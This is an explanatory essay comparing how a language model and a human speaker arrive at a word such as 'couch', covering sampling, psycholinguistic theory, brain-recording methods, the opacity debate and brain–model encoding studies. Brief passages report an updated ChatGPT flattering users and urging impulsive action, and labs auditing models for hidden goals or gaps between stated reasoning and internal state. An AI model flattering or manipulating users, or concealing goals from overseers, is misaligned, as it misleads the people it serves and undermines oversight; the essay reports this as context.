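# Language models, the human brain and the explanation of word choice

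## How a speaker and a language model each arrive at a word

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Programs such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to write their answers one token at a time. People often complain that nobody knows why a model chose a particular word, and a common reply is that nobody can read the reason for a word from a human brain either. The reply compares a computation that engineers built with an act of speech. Different people study the two with different tools, and psychologists were analyzing speech well before such programs existed. How good the comparison is depends on what happens before the word comes out in each case, and on how much of that anyone can observe.

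Suppose a guest tells her host, "I slept on the couch." She could have said "sofa". Both words are accurate, and her host would have understood either.

Three questions about her word are easily confused. The first is which word she was going to say. Her husband has heard her say "couch" for twenty years and would guess it before she finished the sentence. He only needs to remember her habits and doesn't need to know anything about her brain. The second is what process produced the word, meaning what happened, and in what order, between her having something to report and saying the word aloud. The third is why she said "couch" rather than "sofa". The answer to this would be a reason, meaning a consideration on which she based her choice, and not just anything that caused her to say the word. Perhaps her host had called it a couch the night before and she did not want to seem to correct him,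 or she may have had no reason.

Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. The husband predicts the word without knowing the process that produces it. The guest can give her reason ("that's what you called it") without knowing anything about neurons. Philosophers dispute whether a full record of her neurons would contain that reason.

The answer to a why-question also depends on the alternative it names. If someone asked why she said "couch" rather than "floor", the answer would be that she slept on the couch. That fact doesn't explain why she said "couch" rather than "sofa", so this pair is a harder test than most.

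One can ask the same questions about a language model that has just produced the same sentence. Its probabilities already forecast the next word, and its process is a computation that an engineer can write down. It is much less clear whether the model has reasons for choosing a word.

### How a language model produces "couch"

The text so far is "I slept on the". A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them, according to the tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026). In English, most tokens are roughly whole words, often with the space attached. Other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

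The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. At this point, "slept" has the same list in every sentence. A stack of layers rewrites these lists, and each layer can update a list using information from earlier positions. After many layers, the list at the final "the" also depends on "slept" and "on", so researchers call it a contextual embedding.

Only the list at the last position, called h, is used in the next step. The model also stores a list of the same length, w, for every token in its vocabulary. To score a candidate token, the model multiplies h and that token's w number by number and adds up the products. Hydari and Iqbal stress that w is fixed after training, while h changes with every context. "Couch" gets a high score after "I slept on the" and a low one after "The square root of 4 is" because h differs.

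Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of candidate i, the denominator sums over all candidates, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change.

In a vocabulary of three words, "couch" might score 2.0, "sofa" 1.5 and "chair" 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 3 and 0, which raises the probability of "couch" to about 0.72. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.

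| Candidate | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| sofa | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| chair | 0 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged. The odds of "couch" against "sofa" are exp(0.5 / T), or about 1.65 to 1 at a temperature of 1.

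The program then picks a word by generating a random number between 0 and 1. With the temperature at 1, a number up to 0.57 gives "couch", a number between 0.57 and 0.92 gives "sofa", and anything higher gives "chair". If the word is "couch", the program adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token, with "couch" among the inputs. GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral all generate text from left to right in this way, as Jurafsky and Martin note in an earlier draft of their textbook.

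So the last step may be random. Given the same text a hundred times, the toy model would print "couch" about 57 times and "sofa" about 35. It printed "couch" this time both because the computation made "couch" the most likely word, while leaving "sofa" a good chance, and because the random number happened to fall below 0.57. The random number is a cause of the word but not a reason for choosing it.

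How much the draw matters depends on the gap between the leading scores. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the text is "The dog chased", and scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give "cat" a probability of 0.66, "ball" 0.24 and "car" 0.10. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model should put a high probability on "Charles", so the draw will seldom change the word. The gap is narrow when several words fit the context about equally well, most obviously when they are near-synonyms. Chance therefore probably matters most where a reader is tempted to ask why the model chose a particular word.

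Computers usually make this random draw with a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that turns a starting state into a fixed stream of numbers. If an engineer keeps that state constant, along with the model's parameters, the text, the sampling settings and the numerical environment, the model produces the same output every time. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which is described in terms of probability but can be repeated exactly. An engineer who had saved the state could repeat the draw that gave "couch". Customers of a commercial service generally cannot, and a saved state would not be enough, because other requests in the same batch, the low-level arithmetic routines or a change of model version can shift the probabilities before the draw.

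An operator can also remove the random draw by lowering the temperature toward 0. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, describes how sampling in this limit becomes a rule of always taking the token with the highest score. The toy model would then print "couch" every time instead of "sofa", simply because "couch" scores 2.0 and "sofa" scores 1.5.

Some of the half-point may come from text that the user never sees. The input to a model can include instructions from the company that runs it, earlier conversation and documents retrieved by a search, and an instruction to use American English might well make "couch" more likely. The rest comes from the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Anyone with a copy of the model can look up every parameter, but that doesn't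 explain why the model produced a particular word.

### How a speaker produces "couch"

*A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) gives the standard account of how a speaker arrives at a word. The speaker begins with a concept she wants to express, here a long upholstered seat. She then selects a word for it from her mental lexicon, the store of words she knows. At this point she has the word's grammar (it is a noun that takes a plural) but not its sound; psychologists call such an entry a lemma. Next she retrieves the sound form, the consonants and vowel of "couch", and builds a syllable from them. Finally, she prepares the movements of her lips, tongue, jaw and larynx for that syllable and begins to articulate it.

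*Spoken word production* (Levelt, 2001), a shorter statement of the theory, describes lexical selection as "zooming in" on the right item. At this step, the speaker settles on one of the words that her meaning has activated. The guest chooses "couch" over "sofa" here, and because the concept fits both words, it cannot alone determine her choice. On a strict reading of the theory, she has already made that choice when she begins assembling the word's sound form. Many experiments have examined how the candidates compete between activation and selection.

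Fluent speakers produce two or three words a second, or one every third to half a second. In the picture-naming task in *Decoding words during sentence production* (Morgan, Devinsky and colleagues, 2025), the median time from seeing a picture to starting to speak was 758 milliseconds. Participants spent part of that time recognising the picture, but the difference still suggests that in running speech people prepare later words while saying earlier ones.

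Speakers draw on a large vocabulary, but its exact size is unknown. Jurafsky and Martin estimate that young adult speakers of American English know 30,000 to 100,000 words, depending on what counts as knowing a word. Levelt (1993) estimated that educated adults use about 30,000 words in speech, but warned that this figure could be off by a factor of two. A language model's vocabulary has a similar order of magnitude, although many of its tokens are fragments that no speaker would count as words.

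People rarely select the wrong word when they speak. Levelt cites a count by Garnham and colleagues, who found 86 errors of word selection in a corpus of 200,000 spoken words, or about one in 2,300, along with 105 other slips of the tongue. Such counts are the best evidence of how reliably people select words, but they include only errors, so they leave out choices between two words that would both be right, such as "sofa" and "couch".

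Some researchers dispute that the stages follow a strict order. A speaker who means "cat" sometimes says "rat", and the similarity suggests that sound can influence which word is selected. A one-way sequence does not easily allow this. As Morgan and colleagues recount, later theorists proposed that activation flows in both directions between meaning and sound. Others went further and proposed that the stages run in parallel, after experiments showed information about meaning and sound becoming active at nearly the same time. In *Spatio-temporal dynamics of word retrieval in speech production*, Riès, Dhillon and colleagues recorded directly from the cortex of patients and found that activating candidate words and selecting one of them overlapped in both time and place. Researchers still usually name the kinds of information involved as concept, word, sound form and articulation, but they disagree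 about whether these are processed one after another.

Both accounts describe "steps", but the model's are known with more certainty. Engineers know that a model computes scores, applies softmax and draws a number because they wrote the program that way. Psychologists inferred their stages, largely from naming times and slips of the tongue, and could be wrong about them. But none of the engineers' steps is labelled "concept" or "sound form". If a model's layers contain something like a stage at which the meaning is settled but the word is not, researchers have to discover it there, much as they would in a brain.

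### What the recording methods can see

To test the stages against the brain, researchers need a measurement fast enough to follow a word and detailed enough to tell one word from another. No method provides both over the whole brain. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to recover language from neural activity, lists the figures for representative studies, though other laboratories use other settings.

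| Method | What it picks up | Sampling in time | Sampling in space | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | One image every 2 seconds | Cubes 2.6 mm on a side, across the brain | Volunteers |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Voltages at the scalp | 1,024 times a second | 128 electrodes on the head | Volunteers |
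| MEG (magnetoencephalography) | Magnetic fields from neural currents | 1,000 times a second | 208 sensors around the head | Volunteers |
| Electrodes on the cortex | Electrical activity of nearby cell populations | Milliseconds | Contacts 1.33 mm apart in one dense array | Neurosurgical patients |
| Electrodes in the depth of the brain | Voltages near each contact | 1,024 or 2,048 times a second | Scattered points along each probe | Neurosurgical patients |
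| Microelectrodes | Electrical spikes from cells close to the tip | 30,000 times a second | 256 electrodes in one patch of cortex | A few patients |

In ordinary speech, a person says four to six words in the two seconds between fMRI images, and the blood response to each word takes even longer. Each voxel, the cube of tissue measured in an image, covers nearly 18 cubic millimetres and combines the signals from all the cells in it. An fMRI study can show which regions carry information about a word's meaning, but it has little chance of detecting the moment when a speaker chose "couch" over "sofa".

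EEG and MEG are fast enough, but they are weak at locating brain activity. Their sensors sit outside the head, so researchers must infer the probable source from the pattern across the sensors. Placing the sensors close together does not remove this problem, and with EEG the estimate also depends on the researchers' assumed model of the head. EEG is still the most common signal in the literature that Yang and colleagues indexed, with 503 of 920 entries, most likely because it is cheap and anyone can wear the cap.

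Intracranial recording uses electrodes on or in the brain, and Riès and colleagues describe its resolution as milliseconds in time and centimetres in space. Both they and Morgan and colleagues analysed activity between 70 and 150 cycles per second, which gets stronger and weaker with the firing of cells around the electrode. Each contact still combines signals from many thousands of cells. Single-neuron recording requires a microelectrode and further analysis to separate the cells, because several may be firing near one tip. Researchers have used it to find cells in the frontal lobe whose firing before a word is spoken reflects the speech sounds in that word.

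Yang and colleagues point to recordings in which individual neurons responded to different aspects of language from those visible in the summed signal at the same site. Not finding a property of a word in the summed signal is therefore weak evidence that the neurons carry no information about it.

These studies are limited to patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, often to locate the source of epileptic seizures, and medical need determines where the electrodes go. The samples are small. Morgan and colleagues had ten patients, and Riès and colleagues had nine, seven of whom had electrodes over the left hemisphere, the focus of the word-retrieval analysis. One of the seven, whose seizures began in a region of the frontal lobe that the study was examining, made errors on more than 40 per cent of trials, and the researchers analysed his data separately. The others performed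 normally, but an effect of brain disease on their results can't be ruled out entirely.

Speaking is harder to study than listening, and for a long time researchers mostly avoided it. Talking moves the jaw, tongue and head, which contaminates the signals that scanners and scalp electrodes pick up. Researchers also cannot control the words in free speech as they can in a listening experiment, where they choose every word and know when each one begins. They find out what people said only afterwards, and can hardly arrange for enough people to say "couch" enough times for a comparison. Much of what is known about words in the brain therefore comes from experiments in which people lay still and listened.

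Researchers have usually got round this by asking people to name pictures of single objects. Morgan and colleagues extended the method to sentences while keeping tight control. Their patients named six cartoon characters (a chicken, a dog, Dracula, Frankenstein, a ninja and a nurse) and then described scenes in which one character did something to another. A question before each scene, either "Who poked whom?" or "Who was poked by whom?", nudged them towards an active or a passive sentence.

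That control makes it hard to study why a speaker chose a word. When a person sees a picture of a dog and says "dog", the experimenter has picked the word by picking the picture, and the speaker has no equally good alternative. Such experiments can reveal a great deal about how a speaker produces a word, but almost nothing about the choice between "couch" and "sofa". Peterson and Savoy (1998), in *Lexical selection and phonological encoding during language production*, came closer to studying that choice. They used pictures with two everyday names, including one of a couch, and sometimes followed the picture with a written word to find out which of the names the speaker had begun to prepare.

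## The view that people are as opaque as language models

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared language models with brains in an interview on 30 May 2024. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him by video link for a United Nations summit in Geneva. Thompson asked whether OpenAI could yet tell what was going on inside its models. Altman said it had not solved interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Thompson then asked whether that was an argument against releasing more powerful models. Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain "at a neuron-by-neuron level" either, yet people know he can follow rules and can ask him to explain why he thinks something. He added that there were other ways to understand a system, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's models was "extremely well characterized".

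This wording comes from Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a machine-generated transcript whose publisher does not guarantee its accuracy. AI for Good, the platform that held the summit, posted the video under the same title. In the transcript, Altman opens his answer with the remark about brains. A press report, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024), puts the remark after a claim that the models are generally considered safe, as if it were an afterthought.

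Altman's point was narrower than the reply people now give about word choice. He was defending the release of new models, and he argued that people can rely on a system without knowing what its neurons do, as long as they know how it behaves. He did not say that a model, like a person, has hidden reasons. Later in the interview he said that it is a mistake to assume models think like people, and that he tries to see them as "an alien intelligence". This weakens his comparison, because people's long experience of other human beings is part of why they expect Thompson to follow rules.

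His argument also depends on the behaviour being well known. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes a failure in April 2025, when an updated ChatGPT began flattering users extravagantly and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the problem became clear only when users reported it.

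### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) made a philosophical version of the comparison, about decisions such as who gets a loan or parole rather than the choice of single words. Officials give reasons for these decisions, but the reasons do not describe what happened in their brains, and hunches or first impressions that they could not report may have strongly influenced the decisions. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a regulator who insists on seeing a machine's inner workings is asking for something that no judge provides.

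Zerilli and colleagues rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels at which behaviour can be explained: the matter a thing is made of, the way its parts work together, and its beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she is saving for a house, not a catalogue of her brain states. They think that machines should offer explanations like the one about Mary's savings. For example, an insurer's program might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the lowest rate if she had done at most 10 per cent of her driving at night. They support a right to such explanations, and they would probably accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

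Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, that concern is mistaken.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about word choice. Even if nobody knows why the guest said "couch", it can still be true that nobody knows why a model wrote it. At most, it follows that people's word choices are unexplained too.

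Defenders of a double standard deny that people and machines are equally transparent, because engineers can often examine a machine's design and nobody can do the same for a brain. They cite Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and an automatic system pushed the nose down. An engineer most needs to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, and saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing leaves this out. People choose and can change such designs, so they bear a responsibility for them that they do not bear for one another's brains.

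The example fits a flight-control program better than a language model, because Boeing's engineers decided how their system would use its sensor, while no engineer chose the parameters that make a language model more likely to write "couch" than "sofa".

Defenders of a double standard also doubt that a machine can always give an explanation like Mary's. Suppose that a program for recognising dogs in pictures depends on the quantity

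x₁⁷ · x₄ · ∛x₅ / x₂³

where each x stands for the colour of one pixel. This quantity may make a difference to the answer without matching any belief that a person could put into words. A plain-language account of it would be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it was faithful. Such a program would be more open than a person to an engineer studying its design, and less open to someone asking for its reasons. So it is a mistake to treat transparency as a single scale on which people and machines could come out level.

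### What researchers can observe and change

The table compares a speaker and a language model as things to be explained. The entries for the model assume that the researcher has a complete copy of it.

| Point of comparison | Speaker | Language model | What the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A tiny sample of neurons | Every internal value | Explaining the model |
| Repetition | Never from exactly the same state | Exact, if the state and conditions are saved | Explaining the model |
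| Intervention | Limited by medicine and ethics | Any value or connection | Explaining the model |
| Learning history | Mostly unrecorded | Training text on file, usually with the developer | Explaining the model, for insiders |
| Likeness to the observer | Shared biology and long acquaintance | Little of either | Trusting the person |
| Holding to a stated reason | Others notice and object to inconsistency | Little comparable pressure | Trusting the person |

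Researchers can record far less of a human brain than of a language model. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* describes recordings from 579 neurons in patients who were talking. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the researchers recorded about one in 150 million. According to PsyPost, the recordings came from 14 sessions, an average of about 41 neurons per session, or one in 2 billion. Many of the brain's neurons probably have little to do with choosing words, so these fractions overstate what the researchers missed, but nobody can say exactly which neurons to exclude.

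A program can record every activation in a language model, meaning every number the network computes on the way to the next token. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a note by a researcher who studies artificial networks, points out that these recordings contain no noise and that researchers can return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged. Connections are also easier to study in a model, because its parameters specify how strong each one is and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which brain cells connect to which, and a finished map would not give them that information.

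Exact repetition allows an experiment that nobody can do on the guest. To find out whether she said "couch" because her host had, researchers would have to return her to the moment before she spoke and change only her memory of the host's word, to "sofa". Asking her to describe her night again is a poor substitute, because she has now heard herself say "couch". If a model had produced the sentence, an engineer could change that one word in the earlier conversation, keep everything else the same and compare the probabilities of "couch" in the two versions. A large drop would show that the host's word had made a difference, but not whether the model had used it as a reason.

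Researchers can also set any activation in a model to any value. When Thompson asked for an example of progress, Altman named a version of Anthropic's Claude in which researchers had turned up the activity linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, so that it kept steering conversations to the bridge. In animals, neuroscientists can use light to silence selected neurons or make them fire, a method called optogenetics, but in people they can do only what is medically justified.

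Most of these advantages require having the model itself. OpenAI does not publish the code of ChatGPT. When asked about this at Harvard in May 2024, Altman said that the company gave academic researchers access to the parameters of the GPT-4 base model, but Harvard Magazine (2024) found no public information about the programme. He also doubted that explaining every artificial neuron was "the right question to focus on". An ordinary user of a closed model can vary the prompt and read the answers, much like what the host can do with his guest.

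Even knowing the training history helps the developer less than it seems to. The developer can count how often "couch" and "sofa" occur in the training text, whereas nobody counted how often the guest heard either word as a child. But training combines the effects of trillions of tokens in the same parameters, and the finished model contains no record of which sentences made "couch" more likely than "sofa".

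### How far access has led to understanding

Goodfire argues in an essay that models should be easier to understand than living things, because everything needed to understand them is already visible. Goodfire also calls current methods of building models "fundamentally mysterious" and guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world were working full-time on interpretability.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of AI, is more pessimistic. It argues that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than those researchers know about their models, even though the neuroscientists have far worse access. It offers no measure for this comparison and concedes that neuroscience is an older and better-funded field. Its standard for real understanding is how well engineers understood Deep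 Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. They could have said what every number in the program meant. The supplement says interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, but admits that nobody calculated the figure.

Neuroscientists make modest claims for their own field. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) says that recordings of the brain have improved greatly over a decade, but that a theory linking the brain's computations to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive". At a neuroscience conference in 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that researchers who cannot work out the models probably cannot work out the brain. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, her account of the conference, the neuroscientist ccli (2026) agrees with him about this.

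The companies that build language models do not claim to understand them fully. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that every leading laboratory had a team trying to find out what its own AI was doing. Google DeepMind compared its tools to a microscope and said it was looking for discrepancies between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests models for unwanted goals, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques. These statements are about dangerous behaviour, not how well anyone can explain a model's choice of a single word. Still, a laboratory that could read a model's reasons from its activations would have little cause to worry about the discrepancies DeepMind described.

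### Grounds for trusting a speaker

Hill is willing to grant that people and AI systems are equally transparent, but he argues that the demand for more transparency could still be justified because their hidden processes differ. Those in people evolved slowly in similar environments, are stable, and vary little from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from different data and have different goals. A host cannot see into his guest's brain, but he can judge her using what he knows about himself and other people. If a model gave him the same plausible explanation as she did, he would have less basis for judging it, because the process behind it might be unfamiliar to him.

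Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision maker would choose to do. Whether any AI would do this is disputed, but the variety of AI systems is enough to support his objection. He would be equally wary of new kinds of people who varied as widely and changed as fast as AI systems do, so he is not favouring humans as such.

However, familiarity can mislead. Judges, recruiters and doctors rarely have to explain every decision. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people tolerate this because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, some of the trust people place in one another is based on an illusion, much as Zerilli and colleagues suspected. But a record of correct predictions, such as the one the guest's husband has, is still a good reason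 to rely on someone.

People also hold one another to the reasons they give. If the guest says that she used her host's word out of politeness but then keeps correcting his vocabulary, he may well object. People tend to act consistently with their stated reasons to avoid such criticism, so a stated reason can help predict what they do next even if it was wrong about what they did before. Some AI systems use a separate program to explain a network's decisions, and that program does not influence the network's later decisions. A chatbot's explanation becomes part of the text from which it generates its next words, so it can affect the rest of the conversation, but it does not affect the next conversation unless the operator stores it or trains the model on it.

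## The view that brains and language models process language in similar ways

Hill's objection holds only if the hidden processes in people and machines differ. Several neuroscientists, including Uri Hasson, Ariel Goldstein, Evelina Fedorenko, Martin Schrimpf and Jean-Rémi King, think the processes that handle language have important features in common. They argue that brains and language models both use the preceding words to predict the next one, and that both represent a word in its context as a pattern of activity spread over many units. Their claim is stronger than Altman's, which was only that people can rely on a brain or a model without understanding its parts. If they are right, a model that anyone can inspect could help to explain how a person handles words.

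The main evidence comes from people who were listening or reading, so it applies more directly to the host, who heard "I slept on the couch", than to the guest, who chose the word. But some of the same researchers have also recorded people in conversation.

### How an encoding model works

Researchers usually compare models with brains by means of an encoding model, a fitted equation that predicts brain activity from features of the language a person hears. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, describe the method in detail. Ten patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words while electrodes on the cortex recorded their brain activity. The researchers then went through four steps:

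1. They aligned the words with the recording. Software marked the moment at which each word began, and the researchers checked its work by hand. They could then look up the activity at any electrode at a chosen delay before or after each word.
2. They gave the transcript to a language model and saved each word's contextual embedding from one of its layers. If the tokenizer had split a word, they averaged the embeddings of its tokens.
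3. They fitted an equation that predicts the activity from the embeddings, using nine-tenths of the story.
4. They used the equation to predict the activity for the remaining tenth and calculated the correlation between the predicted and the recorded values. They repeated this until every tenth had served once as the test.

The third step uses a method called ridge regression. Let X be a table in which each row is the embedding of one word, and let y be the list of activity values for the same words, at one electrode and one delay. The method looks for a list of weights β, one for each number in the embedding, that makes this sum as small as possible:

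‖y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖²

The first term is the sum of the squared prediction errors. The second is a penalty, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a number α that sets the penalty's strength. The solution is β = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

The penalty is needed because embeddings are long. The largest model that Hong and colleagues tested, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, represents each word by 8,192 numbers, but the nine-tenths of the podcast used for training contains only about 4,500 words. With more weights than words, an equation can match the training data perfectly, including the noise, and then fail on new words. The penalty shrinks the weights, so a feature gets a large weight only if that reduces the errors by more than it increases the penalty.

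With a single feature, x, the weight is Σxy / (Σx² + α), so a larger penalty α shrinks the weight. If Σxy is 100 and Σx² is 200, the weight is 0.5 without a penalty, 0.4 when α is 50 and 0.25 when α is 200. Hong and colleagues tried different values of α and kept the one that predicted best.

They repeated the procedure for every layer of every model at 161 delays, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. A model with 48 layers therefore had 7,728 combinations of layer and delay at each electrode. Each test portion was a continuous stretch of the podcast. Scattered test words would have been easier to predict, because neighbouring words share a topic and the brain activity around them overlaps.

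Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that a model explains, so a correlation of 0.25 means that the model explains 0.0625, or about 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent includes noise in the recordings and activity unrelated to the story, so not all of it reflects a failure of the model. Researchers therefore often divide the model's score by an estimated noise ceiling, the highest score that any model could be expected to reach. One way to estimate the ceiling is to measure how closely different listeners' responses to the same story agree.

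If the noise ceiling is a correlation of 0.5, a model with a correlation of 0.25 reaches half of it. That model explains 6.25 per cent of the variance, which is a quarter of the 25 per cent it could explain. So "50 per cent of the noise ceiling" and "6 per cent of the variance" can describe the same result.

### The founding studies

Schrimpf, Fedorenko and their colleagues made the first of two founding claims in *The neural architecture of language* (2021). They compared 43 language models with fMRI and intracranial recordings from people who were reading sentences or listening to stories. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicted the recordings best and came close to the noise ceiling in two of the three main datasets. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, but models that were better at other language tasks did not. The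 researchers concluded that prediction probably shapes the brain's language system too. But models that predict words well differ from weaker ones in other ways, such as size and training text, so a comparison across models cannot show that prediction itself produced the better fit.

Goldstein, Hasson and their team made the second claim in 2022, with the podcast that Hong and colleagues later used. They first measured how well people predict by asking fifty volunteers to guess each word of the transcript before seeing it. The volunteers were right 28 per cent of the time on average, whereas someone who always guessed "the" would have scored 6 per cent. The share of volunteers who guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it, and the most popular human guess matched GPT-2's top guess for about half of the words.

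This shows that people and GPT-2 often expect the same word, but two systems can make the same prediction by different processes, as when the guest's husband guesses "couch". The team therefore examined recordings from nine patients who had listened to the podcast without being asked to predict anything.

Activity at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere carried information about a word up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. This could have been a trace of the preceding words, since "slept on the" already makes "couch" likely. The team tried to rule this out by removing the information in the previous word, and by replacing the embeddings with random lists of numbers. The early signal weakened but did not disappear.

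A more informative comparison used the words that GPT-2 got wrong. After "Our story begins deep in the", for example, it gave "ocean" a probability of 0.35 and the actual next word, "rainforest", only 0.21. Across such cases, brain activity before the word fitted the word GPT-2 had predicted, and activity afterwards fitted the word the patients heard. This pattern would be expected if the patients had also been anticipating something like "ocean".

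The team also found that about 400 milliseconds after a word began, brain activity was stronger for words with higher surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. In base 2, "rainforest" has a surprisal of about 2.3 bits, and "ocean" would have had 1.5. Before a word began, activity was stronger when GPT-2's prediction of the next word was more confident.

Finally, contextual embeddings predicted brain activity better than static ones, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context. GPT-2's contextual embeddings predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where static embeddings had failed to do so. When the team averaged each word's embeddings over all its occurrences, which removes the context, the advantage disappeared. A decoder that predicted words from brain activity scored 0.74 with contextual embeddings and 0.68 with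 static ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers still dispute what the early signal consists of. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, point out that an equation fitted to activity before a word does not fit the activity after it. The brain therefore does not seem to switch on its response to "rainforest" early. They suggest that it keeps a range of features that fit the likely words and does not commit to one word until it arrives. A language model's probabilities similarly leave several candidates open until the program draws a token.

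### Model size, layer order and attention heads

If better prediction of language goes with a better fit to the brain, larger models should fit better. Hong and colleagues found this in models from four families, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters. The fit rose roughly with the logarithm of the model's size, so each tenfold increase in size added a similar amount. The trend also held within one family, among GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 20 billion parameters that had all learned from the same text, so differences in training text cannot explain it.

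The score for each electrode was the best one over all layers and delays. This gives large models a slight advantage, because the largest had 80 layers and the smallest had six. Longer embeddings did not explain the trend, which remained when the researchers reduced every embedding to 50 numbers, although the scores fell.

The fit stopped improving at around 7 billion parameters, although larger models continued to get better at predicting the podcast's words. Hong and colleagues suspect that half an hour of speech contains too few rare constructions for the largest models to show their advantage. A longer recording could test this. Alternatively, very large models may learn things about text that listeners' brains do not use.

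In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025), Goldstein, Ham and colleagues tested whether the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order of brain responses in time. They used the podcast recordings and GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. For each layer, they found the delay at which its embeddings best predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area. Early layers tended to do best soon after the word began, and later layers at longer delays. The correlation between a layer's position and its best delay was 0.85.

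Unlike the scores described above, this number measures only the order in which the layers reach their peaks, so a model could have a perfect order while predicting very little of the activity. Neighbouring layers also resemble one another, since each revises the output of the one before, so the 48 points are not independent pieces of evidence.

The order was just as clear in the front part of the superior temporal gyrus (0.92) and at the tip of the temporal lobe (0.93), where the peaks for the first and last layers were about half a second apart. Only six electrodes covered the tip of the temporal lobe. Goldstein and colleagues found no clear order in the middle of the superior temporal gyrus, close to where the brain first processes sound. Llama 2 gave similar results.

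Goldstein and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that early layers still represent the previous word, late layers represent the current one, and the layers between are a blend. They built artificial layers by mixing GPT-2 XL's first and last layers in varying proportions. The real layers matched the order in the brain significantly better than the artificial ones. Traditional descriptions of the words, by their sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning, predicted brain activity less well and showed no matching order, though the researchers acknowledge that other versions of these descriptions might do better.

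The result suggests that a region of the brain changes over time in a sequence that resembles the one across a model's layers. It does not mean that the brain is a transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 and Llama are based on. A transformer can process many words in parallel, while a listener has to process them mostly one at a time. Goldstein and colleagues think that a recurrent network, which reuses the same units from one moment to the next, might be closer to what the brain does.

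Layers contain smaller parts called attention heads, which bring information from other words into the embedding of the current one. In "hatch the secret plan", one head may connect "plan" with "hatch", so that the embedding of "plan" reflects what someone is doing to it. Kumar, Sumers and colleagues, whose work Nastase and colleagues review, tested whether the output of individual heads predicts brain activity, using fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories. They used the 144 heads of BERT, a network trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides.

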